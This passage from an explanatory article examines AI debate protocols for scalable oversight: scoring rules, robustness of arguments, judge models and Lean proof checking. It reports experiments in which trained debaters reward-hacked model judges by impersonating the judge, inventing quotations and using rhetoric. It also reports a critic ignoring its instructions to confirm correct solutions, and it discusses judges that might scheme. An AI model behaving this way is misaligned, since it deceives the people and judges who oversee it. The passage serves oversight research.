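In each round, the scoring compares Bob's estimates for the sub-claims with his earlier estimate for the claim above them. If they are inconsistent, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the error and loses points if she predicted the opposite direction. In the last round, the human verdict shows whether Bob's estimate was off. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest Alice can make up for points she lost while Bob was lying consistently.

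For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if at least two of three studies are sound, and in fact all three are. Bob lies and says the drug has only a 10% chance of being effective. Alice says this is too low and lists the three studies.

If Bob now admits that all three are certainly sound, he contradicts his 10%, and Alice gets 0.6 points. To stay consistent, he has to give at least one study no more than a 40% chance of being sound. Alice picks that study, the judge finds it sound, and she also gets 0.6 points. Her opening reward, which depends on how far Bob agrees with her, adds an average of 0.04 points here. Either way, Bob loses 0.64 points by lying. If he had told the truth from the start, he would have lost only the full opening reward of 0.44 points.

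These figures follow from the scoring in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define the condition under which the scoring works. A way of splitting a claim into sub-claims is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated.

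The three studies have a ρ of 1.5. If each is 10% likely to be unsound, the conclusion is at most 15% likely to fail. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10. If exactly one step is wrong every time, and each step is 10% likely to be the wrong one, the conclusion is certain to fail.

Suppose Alice hides a flaw in such a chain, and neither debater can tell which of the ten steps contains it. In the original debate game, Bob would have to pick a step, and Alice would win nine times out of ten. Under these rules, he can say that each step is 90% likely to be right and that the conclusion is certainly unproven. These estimates are consistent. If Alice says one of the 90% estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero.

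But Bob can give the same estimates when all ten steps are true. An honest Alice then gains only 0.1 points instead of the 0.44 she would get with an honest Bob. With three levels of such chains, she gains 0.001 points instead of about 0.2. Under this protocol, Alice therefore gains almost nothing for a true conclusion if her only argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider it safer to reject a true argument than to accept a false one.

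An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, and this led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

The theorem shows that Bob has a good strategy that takes limited computing power, but the proof's method for constructing it requires already knowing the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The proven limit on Bob's effort also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each question.

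Stability covers errors in Bob's estimates. It doesn't help him if the human judge is wrong about the leaf claim, because the scoring treats the judge's verdict as the truth. If Bob correctly gives a false leaf claim a 5% chance of being true and the judge accepts it, he loses 0.95 points.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Suppose people tend to accept cheerful claims and reject gloomy ones. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she can lead the debate to a cheerful but false claim. Bob loses points if he rates that claim honestly. If he predicts the human verdict instead, he may lose points for contradicting himself, because biased verdicts needn't be consistent. Irving suggested that protocols like his rejection rule might cope with some of these errors. Combining that rule with prover-estimator debate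 remains an open problem.

### Winning by showing that an argument is too delicate

Li and colleagues don't use estimates. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Both debaters have agreed at the outset on a rule for combining these statements into an answer, such as majority vote. If the rule doesn't give Alice's answer, she loses immediately. Bob wins if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice must defend her statement about it in the next round. When they reach a leaf claim, a person judges it, and Alice wins if the verdict matches her statement.

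The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while keeping the total weight of any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion at 1 or more. This smallest sum is ρ. He then draws sub-claims at random in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim.

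Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her. At least 17 of those 66 statements must be false for her to be wrong about the majority. Each of the 66 papers therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If she is wrong about the majority, a single draw has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

If Alice claims only 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob would have to check them all to be sure of finding a lie. But if the rules limit ρ to 4, Alice loses for making such a delicate argument, and Bob doesn't have to check any papers.

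The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a conclusion needs one decisive experiment and at least two of three surveys to be sound. The experiment gets a weight of 1 and each survey gets 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob draws the experiment 40% of the time and each survey 20% of the time. If the experiment is unsound, or at least two of the surveys are, he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false statement.

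A split is ρ-stable, as prover-estimator debate defines it, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments. The newer protocol offers stronger guarantees because it works for every individual question and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

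### Who answers all those questions?

At depth *d*, a run of this protocol catches a false answer with a probability of at least ρ^(−*d*). If Alice claims two-thirds of 99 papers at each of three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 290 runs are enough to catch her with 99% probability. The full tree has 970,299 leaf claims. If she could claim a bare majority at each level, Bob would need about 576,000 runs, more than half the number of leaf claims.

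Cleverer rules can't avoid the need for many checks as long as human judgment is a black box. Li and colleagues prove that, for any way of choosing which leaf claims to check, some set of errors would reverse the conclusion and probably escape the checks. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, being right 95% of the time requires checking at least 58 leaf claims. The proof assumes that all the leaf claims are different questions.

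In Li and colleagues' protocol, each run that reaches the bottom uses one human judgment, so 290 runs take up to 290 judgments. The lower bound counts Bob's questions and the judge's together, so it doesn't require people to answer them all. Bob could save human time by searching for a false leaf claim himself and bringing only that one to the judge, but only if he could predict people's answers well enough. Li and colleagues mention that doubly-efficient debate needs just one human judgment, but its debaters' work grows with the size of the whole tree.

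Repeated runs with a human judge also make false rejection more dangerous. The proof that an honest Alice always wins assumes that people agree with her about every leaf claim. Suppose they wrongly reject 1% of true leaf claims at random, and Alice loses the debate if she loses any run. She would win all 290 runs only about 5% of the time.

The judge could instead count how many runs Alice loses. At that error rate, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, assuming people never accept a false leaf claim. The judge would need about 750 runs to tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

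Counting works only if someone draws the leaf claims at random. A dishonest Bob can ignore his weights and lead every run to a single leaf claim that is true but that people reject. Since he makes every choice on the way down, he can reach any of the 970,299 leaf claims. Even if people wrongly rejected only one in 100,000, he would have about ten to choose from.

One remedy would be to let trusted software make the draw. The weights depend only on the agreed rule and Alice's statements, so the software could calculate them without Bob. An honest Alice's risk would then depend on how often people wrongly reject the leaf claims drawn, on average, rather than on the worst case Bob could find. She could lower that rate further by splitting her claims into parts that people find easy to judge.

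Running the debate more times doesn't reduce false acceptance when judges always make the same mistake. Suppose 17 of Alice's 66 papers share a statistical error that the judges don't recognise. The draw will land on one of those papers about a quarter of the time, but the judges will still side with Alice whenever it does.

A low ρ doesn't prevent this either. Suppose Alice says that a contract of 1,000 clauses contains a harmful one and points to clause 412. Her conclusion depends entirely on that clause, so Bob always draws it, and ρ is 1, the lowest possible value. But if the judge misreads clause 412, the verdict is wrong. Fractional block sensitivity measures how hard it is to find a lie, and is a poor guide to how many claims the judge can misjudge before the conclusion changes.

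### One prover and a spot check

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) requires that a conclusion still hold if a certain number of answers are wrong, no matter which ones. It also removes the opponent, because debate's reliance on two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic.

In one model, the task is a computation that puts many questions to an oracle, which might be a person. The computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The definition accounts for the fact that a wrong answer may change which questions come next.

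One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover, an AI system, runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes later changes detectable.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, with those answers, produces the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to the oracle, and rejects the result if any answer differs from the record.

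Suppose the computation uses the answers to a million questions and ε is 1%. To change the result, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 10,000 answers. The verifier asks people only 200 of the questions, and the chance that all 200 miss the falsified answers is less than 14%. A second round of 200 reduces that chance to under 2%. The number of human judgments depends on ε, not on the size of the computation.

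Robustness also protects the result against people's own mistakes. Even if people would answer up to 10,000 of the million questions wrongly, asking them all million would still give the right result. Because ε is a fraction of the questions in this computation, the margin for error can't disappear in the way Wei Dai feared for Irving's rule.

But people's mistakes and the prover's falsified answers count against the same margin. If people get 0.5% of the questions wrong, the prover can change the result by falsifying slightly more than another 0.5%. The verifier would need 400 questions to catch that as reliably as before. A misconception that affects more than 1% of the questions could use up the whole margin by itself.

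The spot check is also strict. An honest prover whose record differs from the judges' answers on 1% of the questions would pass 200 checks only 13% of the time. Tolerating more mismatches would require a computation that can withstand more wrong answers. If the result would still be correct with 5% of the answers wrong, for example, the verifier could ask 400 questions and allow up to 11 mismatches. The honest prover would then nearly always pass, while a prover who falsified 5% of the answers would pass only about 2% of the time.

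Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people the same question may not be enough. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 questions all being answered correctly, and a majority of five people decides each one. Three wrong answers to the same question are enough to reverse the conclusion, so it is guaranteed to survive at most two wrong answers out of 5,000, or 0.04%. With ε at 0.04%, the verifier has to make 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers.

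Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that needs only one answer from the oracle and doesn't require a robust computation, but the oracle must have a particular algebraic structure. A database can be given that structure, but there is no reason to expect human judgment to have it. All their protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation, so they don't cover tasks that people don't know how to specify.

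### Which real arguments are robust?

The proposals differ in what they tolerate and in how much they ask of people:

| Protocol | Wrong human answers | Errors in estimated probabilities | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving's rejection rule | Tolerated on up to ε of a stated distribution | No estimates | Depends on the debate it is added to |
| Prover-estimator debate | Not tolerated | Tolerated if the argument is stable | One per debate |
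| Li and colleagues' protocol | Not tolerated | No estimates | One per run |
| Chen and colleagues' spot check | Tolerated on up to ε of the computation's own questions, less what the prover falsifies | No estimates | 2/ε |

The best candidates for these rules are scientific conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the answer. The proof uses repeated majority votes, a technique that John von Neumann developed to correct errors. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, unlike the results of the ten safety experiments, which shared an assumption. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent.

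Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. They suggest that the coder provide enough tests to make the change probably correct even if some tests prove less than they seem to. This could support a claim that the program usually works, but a claim that it works on every possible input is much more fragile, because one failure makes it false.

Claims that something is absent have the same weakness. The claim that a 1,000-clause contract contains no harmful clause has a ρ of 1,000, because it is true only if every clause is harmless. The claim that the contract does contain a harmful clause has a ρ of 1 when Alice points to the clause. Extra reviewers may make each judgment more reliable, but the claim of absence still depends on every clause.

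In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that requiring stability also rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples of obfuscated arguments, but she thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. In the puzzle about the water jets, for instance, an honest debater could have supported the argument about perpetual motion with a measurement.

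A fragile argument can still be easy to check. A good mathematician may be able to find a false lemma in a proof without testing every step. Barnes wants a protocol that accepts long, delicate arguments when the debaters could quickly find any flaw, and rejects them when they couldn't. Limits on ρ don't make this distinction, because they depend on the argument's structure and not on what the debaters know.

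Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant problems involve either precise arguments, such as mathematical proofs, or conclusions from noisy evidence. Debaters could then give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The contract doesn't fit either category. Its safety depends on every clause, as a proof depends on every step, but people still have to judge whether a clause is harmful.

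## When a trained model answers in the human's place

Most of these protocols need at least one verdict per debate, so even a modest training run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, needs 51,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, one person would need more than four years of full-time work. Developers therefore usually let a judge model decide and ask people to label only a sample.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's researchers say they expect current AI systems to supply the training reward for the next generation. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for people to judge quickly. The researchers envision people writing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. A debate that narrows properly solves the problem of length, because a leaf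 claim is short enough for a person to judge, but it doesn't reduce the number of verdicts needed.

### From human labels to a judge model

Developers can build a judge model like this:

1. People judge the leaf claims from a first batch of debates.
2. Developers train a model to predict those verdicts.
3. The model judges the debates used for training.
4. From time to time, people label leaf claims from newer debates, and the developers retrain the model on them.

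Developers can also skip the second step and simply instruct an existing model to judge, as most experiments do.

A model trained on human labels can be wrong because the labels are wrong or because it mispredicts what people would say. With enough labels, it can average out people's careless mistakes, but it will learn the misconceptions they share. Suppose people misjudge 10% of claims and the model disagrees with them on 4%. The model is then wrong on 6% of claims if it disagrees only where people are wrong, and on 14% if it disagrees only where they are right. If its disagreements are independent of people's mistakes, it is wrong on 13.2%.

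Finally, the claims change as the debaters learn what the model accepts. Suppose nearly every claim with a quotation in the first batch was true, because no debater had yet invented a quotation. The model may learn to treat quotation marks as a sign of truth, and it will agree with people on that batch. A debater that discovers this will start inventing quotations, and the model will accept them even though a person who looked them up would not. Retraining on new labels fixes this only if the labelers aren't fooled too.

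### What the safety case assumes about people

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They compare its answers with those of an imaginary process, called M, that works out every argument and counterargument in full and asks a simulated human to judge every leaf. For their safety case to hold, debate must reproduce M's answers with only small errors, and most of M's answers must be true.

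M's answers can be trusted only if the human input is good. Buhl and colleagues break this condition into two claims, that people's systematic error on these questions is bounded and that the systematic error of the model simulating them is bounded too. They expect random errors to cancel out during training.

The questions concern AI research and exclude value judgments, partly because people should be less biased on such questions. Buhl and colleagues give examples of tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, but don't specify the distribution of leaf claims any further. Since M consults the judge at every leaf, the judge has to be reliable on claims the debaters could have reached as well as those they did.

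Buhl and colleagues would accept trial debates as evidence about human judges. In subjects such as mathematics, developers could compare human verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they could check that the verdicts look roughly reasonable and don't show known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have unknown biases, and that it isn't clear how low the error has to be.

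The answer to that last question depends partly on how much damage errors can do. Because developers can't tell where the reward goes wrong, the safety case treats every remaining error as the worst possible action. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. The argument works only if sabotaging the research would take clearly more than ten. However, a leaf error rate of 1% doesn't guarantee that only 1% of the agent's actions are bad.

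Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the judge model will scheme by deliberately misrepresenting what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They would test whether the model is capable of this, and they leave open whether a judge capable enough for the job could pass. But a judge too weak to scheme may also be easier to fool. Testing for deception also does little to detect honest mistakes in predicting people's answers, which are the problem seen in experiments so far.

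### Training with and without a critic

An early positive result came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where debaters trained to win arguments about stories made a model judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debater had to produce the answer itself. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on a model's ratings.)

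One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, it criticised her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the correct answers only for measurement.

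The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. Accuracy can be high even when a judge accepts most wrong answers. For example, if 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, it is right 79% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.34. The researchers counted a falling coefficient as *reward hacking*, or earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

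When Alice trained without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob as critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from only four runs with a critic and three without. Keeping performance at its peak matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each update) to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

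Without a critic, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments she added to her solutions. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, Alice didn't learn to do this, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Bob exploited the judge to some extent. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws. Late in training, he rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when his instructions told him to. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The word limit prevents that, but it may also keep him from explaining a subtle error properly.

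The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

In another test, the researchers used the correct verdicts as Bob's training signal. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. An honest debater could face the same problem at a leaf claim if it knows the claim is false but can't get the judge to see why.

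These results are more encouraging than the earlier experiment's, in which critics learned to condemn every solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the debaters in that experiment could solve most of their easier problems before training. Perhaps that left the critic with few real errors to find, so it had more to gain from rhetoric.

Training only needs correct answers to earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so the solutions in that experiment could keep improving while the judge got worse. A judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones makes many mistakes but still rewards correct answers more often. Training with this judge goes wrong when a debater finds a kind of wrong answer that it accepts more than 70% of the time.

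Google DeepMind's researchers don't mind if Bob lies, because they would deploy only Alice's first answer. But his lying does matter to someone who wants to rely on the outcome of a particular debate.

### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a judge model benefits from a critic. They didn't train any debaters. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debates, a second copy of the stronger model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

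The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge checked the answer for itself in a sample of debates that ended in a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
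| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. If a critic says a program fails on a certain input, for instance, such a judge works through the program on that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement as if weighing testimony.

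The critic helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings, while the rate at which judges rejected correct answers hardly changed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so they can't say which matters more. The critic helped only in the most capable pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) also reports gains in mathematics and describes a minimum capability that the judge needs.

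These critics were free to agree and had not been trained to win. The successful judges were about as accurate as their critics, which is good when the critic is trying to be right. But a critic trained to make the judge say no, like Bob, could exploit a judge that relied on the critic's opinion. Judges are better protected when they check the claim themselves, and a debate can encourage this by requiring them to record the check. The programmers who had to produce a test case before calling a program faulty made few mistakes.

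### What carries over to people

No person judged a debate in the training experiments, so those experiments don't measure how often people misjudge leaf claims. Google DeepMind's judge wasn't trained to predict human verdicts, and it judged final answers to whole problems. Even after finding a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it might have had to solve the problem itself, because a flawed solution can end in the right answer. Judging a well-chosen leaf claim should be easier.

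In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models, with about a billion parameters each, in a version of prover-estimator debate about long stories. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the leaf claims in place of a human, with a majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou report that the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But models this small may have been too weak for the task, and Guan and Hou treated the larger models' verdicts as the truth without comparing them with people's.

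Direct evidence about people is disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* challenges a 2025 claim that training on human feedback can make models better at misleading people. It reports bugs and describes them as serious enough to threaten that conclusion, but gives only partial evidence that fixing them would overturn it.

The danger of a fixed judge probably does carry over. A debater can try a trick on a judge model thousands of times, which it could never do with a person. If the judge model predicts people well, some tricks that work on it will also work on people.

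### Auditing the claims that debates end on

Developers can measure the combined error by auditing finished debates. Software draws leaf claims at random from the latest stage of training. Experts with access to the sources and plenty of time then judge the claims without seeing the judge model's verdicts. The share of claims on which the model and the experts differ reflects mistakes in the labels, misprediction and drift together.

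If ordinary labellers judge the same claims, developers can also see where the errors come from. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,500 claims, the model disagrees with the experts on 3% and the labellers disagree with them on 1%. Better labels would then help little, because most of the error comes from the model. If the model and the labellers now disagree on 2.4% of claims, but disagreed on only 0.5% before training, the increase is due to drift.

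A 1% error rate calls for hundreds or thousands of checks:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if the audit finds no errors | 299 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if the audit finds one error | 473 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if the audit finds three errors | 773 |
| Estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a point | About 1,500 |
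| Estimate a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 points | About 9,500 |

The first figure comes from 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. This is the chance that a judge with a 1% error rate gets through 299 checks without an error. A judge with a 0.5% error rate would do so only 22% of the time, so developers should decide in advance how many errors to allow and choose the sample size to match.

If three experts each spend half an hour on every claim, 299 claims take about 450 hours of expert time. Measuring false acceptance separately takes longer. If only one leaf claim in ten is false, developers need about 3,000 claims to get 300 false ones, which takes about 4,500 hours.

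Developers have to repeat the audit as the debaters learn. After developers retrain the judge on the audited claims, they need new claims for the next audit.

Random sampling finds common tricks well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that such tricks may spread easily, since learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. But a sample of 299 debates has a 74% chance of missing a trick that appears in one debate in 1,000.

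An audit of finished debates also misses the judge's errors that debaters avoid. An honest debater may leave out a true claim because it predicts that the judge will reject it. The judge never rules on that claim, but its weakness has still influenced the debate. Developers could look for such cases by having the debaters also argue some randomly chosen branches, then auditing the leaf claims where those branches end.

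## Letting a proof checker decide the last step

A judge model learns to judge from people or other models, and a persuasive debater can exploit its mistakes. A *proof checker* applies fixed rules to a proof in a formal language, so confident wording has no effect on it. If the last step of a debate is an inference, a proof checker can decide it without a human judge. But someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the debaters' claim.

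### What a checker settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language. Much of the software only helps with the writing, for instance by filling in routine steps. A bug in that part does little harm, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the finished proof. Many proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

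Belief bias doesn't affect Lean's kernel. It would reject the argument about addictive things and cigarettes, however believable the conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The kernel also applies the same standard every time, whereas mathematicians disagree about which informal arguments count as proofs.

A rejected or missing proof shows much less than an accepted one. The claim may be true and the proof badly written, or nobody may have had time to write one. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) write in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that a formal proof might take a person ten times as long to write as an informal one. An accepted proof can settle a debate, but the lack of one shouldn't count as evidence that the claim is false.

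Even an accepted proof depends on things people have to trust, such as the kernel, which could have a bug. Independent checkers reduce this risk, since a proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark for such checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, launched in 2026.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three standard ones, but anyone can add more, and an axiom such as 0 = 1 would make every statement provable. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists both loopholes, along with `native_decide`, a command that makes a proof depend on the result of running compiled code, so people have to trust the compiler too.

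These loopholes are easy to check for, because Lean can print every axiom a proof depends on, including any "sorry". When OpenAI published formal proofs of ten research results in August 2026, the repository listed a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

A dishonest debater could also tamper with a definition. If Alice defines "prime" to mean "odd", her theorems about primes will look normal but will actually be about odd numbers. To prevent this, someone else can put the statement and its definitions in a separate file, and software can confirm that her proof establishes exactly that statement.

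### The account that can't be overdrawn

Suppose Alice claims that no withdrawal can take a bank account below zero. In fact the bank's software never checks the balance, so a customer with $2 can withdraw $3 and end up with −$1. Alice submits this theorem:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

The first two lines state that any balance minus any withdrawal is at least 0. The last part, `Nat.zero_le _`, is the proof. It refers to a fact in Lean's library that every natural number is at least 0, and the kernel accepts it.

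The problem is the symbol ℕ, which stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If Alice had written ℤ, for the integers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and her statement would be false. The kernel correctly accepted her proof, but her theorem is about a kind of subtraction that never goes below zero, so it shows nothing about the bank.

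Lean also defines division by zero as 0. Suppose Alice claims that every server responds in under a second on average, and her formal statement divides each server's total response time by its number of responses. A server that never responds has an average of 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0, so it satisfies her claim.

A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every whole number between 3 and 8 is prime" is false, because 4 isn't prime. But if someone swaps the bounds when formalizing it, the statement becomes "every whole number greater than 8 and less than 3 is prime." No number meets both conditions, so this version is easy to prove.

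Conventions like these can also make a true claim unprovable. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) describe an AI translation of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the formal version, but it doesn't contain the identity matrix. An honest debater with this translation would look for a proof that doesn't exist.

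### How often the translation is wrong

A *faithful formalization* is a formal statement that means the same as the informal claim it stands for. Researchers have found many unfaithful formalizations, even in collections they had used for years.

One of these collections, miniF2F, contains 488 competition problems in both ordinary and formal language. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half the problems and corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable, for instance because a bracket was missing. Another 169 were easier than the original problems. Some covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers, and others added a helpful assumption.

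*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues that translation errors are easier to find when someone tries to write the proofs. This catches statements that are unprovable, because the attempt fails, but not statements that are too easy, which just have shorter proofs. Debate has the same weakness, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to prefer translations that are too easy.

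AI systems now do much of the translating. Ospanov and colleagues tested one, Herald, on miniF2F. A model judge had rated about 97% of its translations as correct, but Lean experts found only about 66% correct. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem and the experts checked only the first translation that Lean could process.

With a single attempt per problem, model judges were often stricter than the experts. On one half of miniF2F, the model accepted 58.6% of the translations from another system, Kimina, while the experts accepted 88.1%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the model more chances to approve something by mistake. A debater who can try out many translations on a judge model will have the same chances to get a wrong one approved.

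Difficult claims may also get worse translations, at least among those that get proved. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examined statements that two small AI provers had proved. An automatic check flagged 6% to 10% of them as unfaithful translations for MATH-500, a collection of school and competition problems, and 29% to 88% for the harder AIME competition. The AIME figures come from few proofs, but the gap is plausible because a weak prover can rarely solve a hard problem as stated, so a large share of what it does prove will be problems that the translation accidentally made easier.

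Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They first checked whether each translation *compiled*, meaning that Lean could read it as a well-formed statement. Two model judges then graded whether it was faithful. An agent based on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7% of the statements. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

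Lean's error messages caused part of the problem. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, 54 translations compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. When it could see the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The agent produced many more good translations with the error messages, but it also got some textbook statements to compile by changing their meaning. Across all versions of the agent that could see error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

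Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, this time as the judge, rejected 54 of the compiling translations, but two other AI models reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. These errors affected 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's. The true error rates are probably higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers. Astra and Opus may also have seen the textbooks in training.

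### Can people spot a bad translation?

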